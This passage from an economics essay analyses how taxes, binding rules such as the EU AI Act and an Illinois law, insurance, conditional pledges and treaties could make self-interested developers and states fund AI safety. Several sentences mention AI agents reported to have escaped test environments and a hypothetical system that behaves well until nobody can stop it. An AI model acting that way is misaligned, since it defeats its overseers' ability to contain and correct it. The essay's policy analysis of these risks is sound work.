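By the same arithmetic, foreigners would also get 96% of the protection from a global catastrophe. If an American government ignored them, the two omissions would cancel out. They don't cancel when either the gains from AI or the protection from restricting it stay mainly at home. The leading country gets most of the profits, tax revenue and military advantages from its lead, so it has too little reason to guard against extinction. If it restricts AI to protect its workers' jobs, it keeps the protection while foreigners bear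 much of the loss, so it may well restrict too much. The critics' argument is therefore sound for local harms, but the opposite is true for existential risk.

Export controls differ from both cases because they slow down somebody else. In the race model, they increase the leader's lead, which lets the leader be more careful, but they may also increase enmity. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the leader's chosen safety level stays at 0.4.

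## Arrangements under which self-interested people would pay

The argument that selfish people leave safety to others has six steps, and an arrangement that makes one of them fail can get safety work paid for even if nobody becomes less selfish. Governments have used most of these arrangements against other dangers, from oil spills to the thinning of the ozone layer. But most of the arrangements assume that someone will survive the disaster to collect a fine or go to court.

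### Taxes and binding rules

Compulsion works even if people are selfish and one contribution hardly matters, because it removes the choice in step 6. A tax of $100 a head pays for the $34 billion programme whether or not anyone would have volunteered, and leaves each taxpayer $900 better off.

Jones ends his paper on AI safety spending by noting that AI laboratories' decisions have huge externalities and asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, to fund safety research. He doesn't work the idea out, but such a tax could raise a lot of money. A 1% tax on all the capital spending, not just chips, that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 would raise about $7 billion, nearly four times what the thirteen main funders of AI safety expected to give that year.

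A chip tax would also make computing power more expensive, so developers would buy a little less. But a careful developer would pay the same tax per chip as a reckless one, so the tax would not reward care. Trout (2025) makes a similar complaint in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* about America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

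A tax could instead equal the expected harm. If a training run adds one in a billion to every American's risk of death, the expected harm to 340 million people, valuing each life at $10 million, is $3.4 million. A tax of that size would make the developer take the harm into account. If the run adds one in a million, the right tax is $3.4 billion. Nobody can yet say which figure is closer for any actual system. If only one country taxes chips, developers may also build their data centres elsewhere.

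Rules that bind every developer have an advantage over taxes because they reduce the cost of caution. The developer with revenue of $40 billion would lose $2 billion from a three-month delay because customers would move to its rivals, but if the rivals also had to delay, most of those customers would have no alternative.

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The largest fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). For the developer in the example, 3% is $1.2 billion. The Act doesn't require the three-month delay. If it did, and rivals obeyed, the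 fine would probably be enough to make a selfish developer comply. But if rivals ignored the law, the developer would do better to pay $1.2 billion than to lose $2 billion by delaying. Exclusion from the European market would be a stronger threat. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it $8 billion.

The Act sets higher fines for some other offences. Companies that offer apps for making nude images of people without their consent can be fined up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

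Enforcement has so far consisted of questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. These gaps in detection are a serious weakness, because a fine deters a selfish company only in proportion to its chance of being caught.

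Illinois has a weaker law, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the laws of California and New York by requiring an independent audit every year. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers that make the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay an outsider to check that they do. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on its findings.

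The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in $3 million in about 40 minutes. The developer also writes its own plan, so a selfish company could avoid penalties by promising very little. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Their support is only weak evidence for the theory that companies will accept restraints that also bind their rivals, because they give up so little under this one.

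### Liability and insurance

Liability addresses step 3, the claim that the benefit of safety reaches everyone whether they paid or not. If a court will make a developer pay for the harm it causes, the developer keeps much of the benefit of being careful.

Suppose a developer runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, and a precaution costing $25 million would remove the risk. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would buy the precaution. But a developer with only $10 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save it only $10 million in expected payments, and it would refuse. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*. If the accident would kill everybody, the precaution would save the developer nothing in expected payments, however rich it is, because nobody would be left to sue.

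A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, but the insurer has a reason to make the company careful. It can inspect customers, charge the risky ones more, or refuse to cover them. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. If the law made the developer in the example carry $20 billion of insurance on top of its own $10 billion, the precaution would save the developer and insurer together $30 million in expected payments. An insurer that understood the risk could then offer a discount large enough to make the precaution worth buying.

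Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks (it didn't fund his article), thinks $20 billion is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. The largest technology companies could pay that much themselves, so he doesn't expect insurance to make them much more careful by covering damages they couldn't otherwise pay. He expects it to help more by encouraging shared research. If the leading developers jointly owned their insurer, an accident at any of them would cost them all money, giving them a selfish reason to pay together for safety methods that none of them could profit from alone.

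This won't happen by default, because existing policies almost certainly exclude damage from failures of critical infrastructure, and their limits are far too low for a catastrophe. Trout proposes a law that would make a few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes and forbid them to buy it from their own subsidiaries. Insurers he spoke to might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the sum insured, but probably not much more than $500 million. To reach $2 billion, the government would have to encourage the developers to form a joint insurer, as nuclear operators did, or threaten to make insurance companies pool the risk. Even at 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million, or half a percent of revenue for the developer with $40 billion in revenue.

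Critics doubt that insurers can tell which AI companies are dangerous. Trout accepts that this is hard, but argues that even a crude premium based on the size of a company's operations would discourage it from deploying its systems too widely. He also found that insurers have coped fairly well with catastrophic dangers they knew about but couldn't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, and badly with those they hadn't considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

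He accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but hopes that measures against smaller catastrophes will also reduce that risk. This is plausible for an agent that escapes from a test environment, because a small escape and a disastrous one may begin in the same way. It is much less plausible for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because there would be no insurance claims before then, and its developer's premiums might even fall.

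Trout suggests that the government charge premiums even for disasters that no insurer will cover, and spend the money on safety. For extinction, these premiums would really be a tax, with the same problem that setting the rate requires knowing a probability that is unknown.

### Promises that bind only if others join

Suppose ten companies can each adopt a safeguard that costs the adopter 5 and gives all ten companies a benefit of 1 each. A company that adopts it alone loses 4. If all ten adopt it, each receives 10 and pays 5, for a net gain of 5. But no company has a selfish reason to adopt it, because refusing saves 5 and loses only 1, whatever the others do.

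The companies could instead sign a pledge that binds only if all ten sign. A company that signs gains 5 if all the others sign and loses nothing if they don't. Step 5, the claim that one contribution changes very little, no longer holds under this *conditional commitment*, because a single refusal stops all ten companies from adopting the safeguard.

Requiring all ten signatures gives each company a veto, so a single company that thinks the danger is imaginary could block the agreement. Lowering the threshold to nine removes the veto but brings back free riding. Once nine have signed, the tenth gains 9 by refusing and only 5 by joining. A company would still sign if it expected exactly eight others to, since it would then gain 4 instead of nothing. But each would rather be the one left out, so they may all wait for one another.

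Even the pledge that requires all ten companies works only if the other nine would really give up the safeguard when one refuses, and they might not. They could write a new pledge among themselves and gain 4 each instead of nothing. If the tenth company expects them to do that, it will refuse the original pledge and gain 9.

Companies might also sign and then not comply. If all ten sign and one secretly leaves out the safeguard, it gets 9 instead of 5. To prevent this, each company could put down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. If inspectors always catch cheats, any deposit above 4 is enough. If they catch one cheat in ten, the deposit has to exceed 40, eight times the cost of the safeguard. Good verification therefore allows much smaller deposits. Yearly audits like those in Illinois could provide some of it, although a risky training run is easier to hide than factory smoke. The White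 House accord of September 2026 was voluntary, so a signatory that cheated would lose no deposit.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and governments would file plans saying what they would do if particular dangers appeared. A company could post a bond that it would forfeit if the danger appeared and it failed to act. The registry would also let companies see how others intended to respond, which matters because each is less willing to make sacrifices when it doubts that the rest will. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. That condition protects a careful company from being exploited, but it gives no company a reason to adopt safeguards in the first place.

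The all-ten pledge can also fail because a company that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, so it may not bother. If all ten think this way, nobody signs. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy called a *dominant assurance contract*. An organiser promises that, if the pledge fails, every company that signed will receive a bonus of, say, 1. Signing then brings a company 5 if the other nine sign and 1 if any of them refuse, while refusing brings nothing in either case. Signing is better whatever the others do, so all ten sign and the organiser never pays the bonus. The organiser could also charge each company a fee for a successful pledge, as long as the fee is less than 5.

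In laboratory experiments, the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas found that bonuses of this kind made groups more likely to reach a funding target. But the organiser has to know that everyone would gain. If one company thinks the safeguard is worthless, it refuses, and the organiser owes the other nine a bonus. Those nine might even sign because they expect the pledge to fail. The scheme is also hard to extend to 340 million citizens, since one refusal could defeat a contract that everyone must sign, and any lower threshold tempts people to leave the signing to others.

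### Treaties and clubs of states

A government can make its citizens and companies pay, but no court can make a powerful state keep a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) therefore asked which environmental treaties would be *self-enforcing*, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

His reasoning is easy to follow if the ten companies are countries instead. Six countries that adopt the safeguard gain 1 each. If one leaves, the remaining five would only break even, so they presumably give up and the country that left loses its gain of 1. This makes a treaty with six members stable. A treaty with seven is unstable because a member that leaves gets 6 from the others' safeguards instead of 2. Under the stable treaty the ten countries gain 30 in total, compared with 50 if all had joined.

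If the safeguard were twice as good, so that each adoption gave every country 2, three countries would be enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and a fourth member would do better by leaving. The stable treaty would shrink to three members and bring 45 out of a possible 150. This is Barrett's discouraging result that treaties tend to achieve least when there is most to gain from cooperation. Existential risk seems to be an extreme case of this.

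AI may be an easier case than this example. If only the United States and China are close to building the most dangerous systems, each knows that the agreement will collapse if it leaves, so neither can count on the other to carry on alone. But cheating may be harder to deter. In Barrett's treaties, the other countries respond to cheating by withdrawing their own efforts. That deters a country that expects to deal with the same neighbours for decades, but it won't deter one that expects a few months' head start to give it lasting dominance.

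Penalties for outsiders can make larger agreements stable. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in ozone-depleting gases with countries that hadn't joined. The commitment was also conditional, since the treaty took effect only after at least eleven countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of these gases had ratified it.

William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a similar club for climate change, whose members would set a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from non-members. In his model, countries did little without penalties, but small tariffs were enough to attract many members. The tariffs worked less well when the carbon price was high.

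In the original ten-country example, suppose each member can impose a penalty of 1 on every outsider at no cost to itself. Once there are five members, a sixth country gains 1 by joining and nothing by staying out, and the incentive to join grows until all ten are members. With only three members, a fourth would lose 1 by joining. A club therefore needs several large countries willing to start it.

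An AI club could deny outsiders advanced chips, cloud services or access to its markets. This might persuade middle-sized countries to join, since they depend on others for chips. It would work less well on the United States or China, the countries whose membership matters most. A partial club is also less useful for AI than for climate change. If the countries responsible for nine-tenths of the world's emissions stop emitting, they have dealt with most of the problem, but if nine of the ten leading AI developers are careful, the tenth may still cause the catastrophe.

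### Leaving the bill to later generations

The philosopher John Broome challenged step 2, the claim that the cost falls now. In *Climate Matters* (2012), he argued that people could deal with climate change without any sacrifice by letting later generations bear the cost. He thought it would be better if the living made the sacrifice, but they had shown little willingness to.

Suppose, as in Gardiner's problem of successive generations, that people today lose 10 by cutting emissions and spare their successors a loss of 30. If they borrow 10 and leave their successors to repay 15, they lose nothing and their successors are still 15 better off. The borrowed 10 comes out of present investment, because savers buy government bonds instead of financing factories and houses. People today consume as much as before, and the next generation inherits fewer factories and a debt, along with a better climate.

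When the risk is extinction, borrowing becomes more expensive as the danger grows, because bondholders get their money back only if somebody survives to repay it. If there is a 10% chance that everyone will die before the bond falls due, it has to repay about $111 to be worth as much as a certain $100. If the chance is 50%, it has to repay $200. If the catastrophe happens anyway, the bondholders have given up their money and get nothing in return, so the cost falls on people living now after all.

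When the risk is small, the extra interest is small too, and borrowing might work for a safety programme that pays off over several generations. Borrowing helps less if advanced AI is only a decade away, because the people who repay the debt will mostly be the people who took it on. It also can't compensate everyone for a delay, because money from future generations can't restore the years a dying person loses by missing the chance of a cure.

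### Appeals to survival and appeals to posterity

Campaigners can warn people that they might die, or try to weaken step 1 by asking people to care about those who aren't yet born. Appealing to survival doesn't require anyone to change their values, but it supports only some requests. It gives a citizen almost no selfish reason to donate $100, but a good one to support a tax that everyone pays. Someone who wants the government to monitor wastewater for new viruses can therefore appeal to voters' fear of catching them, without first convincing those voters that trillions of future people matter.

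An appeal to posterity can justify a donation only to someone who already cares about strangers or can come to care about them. Some evidence suggests that people's attitudes can change. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people whether going from 80% of humanity dying to everyone dying was worse than going from no deaths to 80%. Only about a quarter thought it was. About half did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when told that survivors would go on to build a very good future. Many people seem to neglect later generations because they haven't thought about them. But the participants were only giving opinions and didn't have to give anything up.

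Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions about climate change on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Making the problem feel closer to participants' own lives strengthened belief in climate change the most, by 2.3%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Frightening information made people 12.1% more willing to share a message. None made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

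These results are about climate change, so they may not carry over to a danger that could kill the participants within a decade. They suggest that both kinds of appeal are better at winning agreement than at getting people to give something up. This matters less when campaigning for a tax or a binding rule, which needs agreement more than voluntary sacrifice, but gains of two or three per cent won't win many votes.
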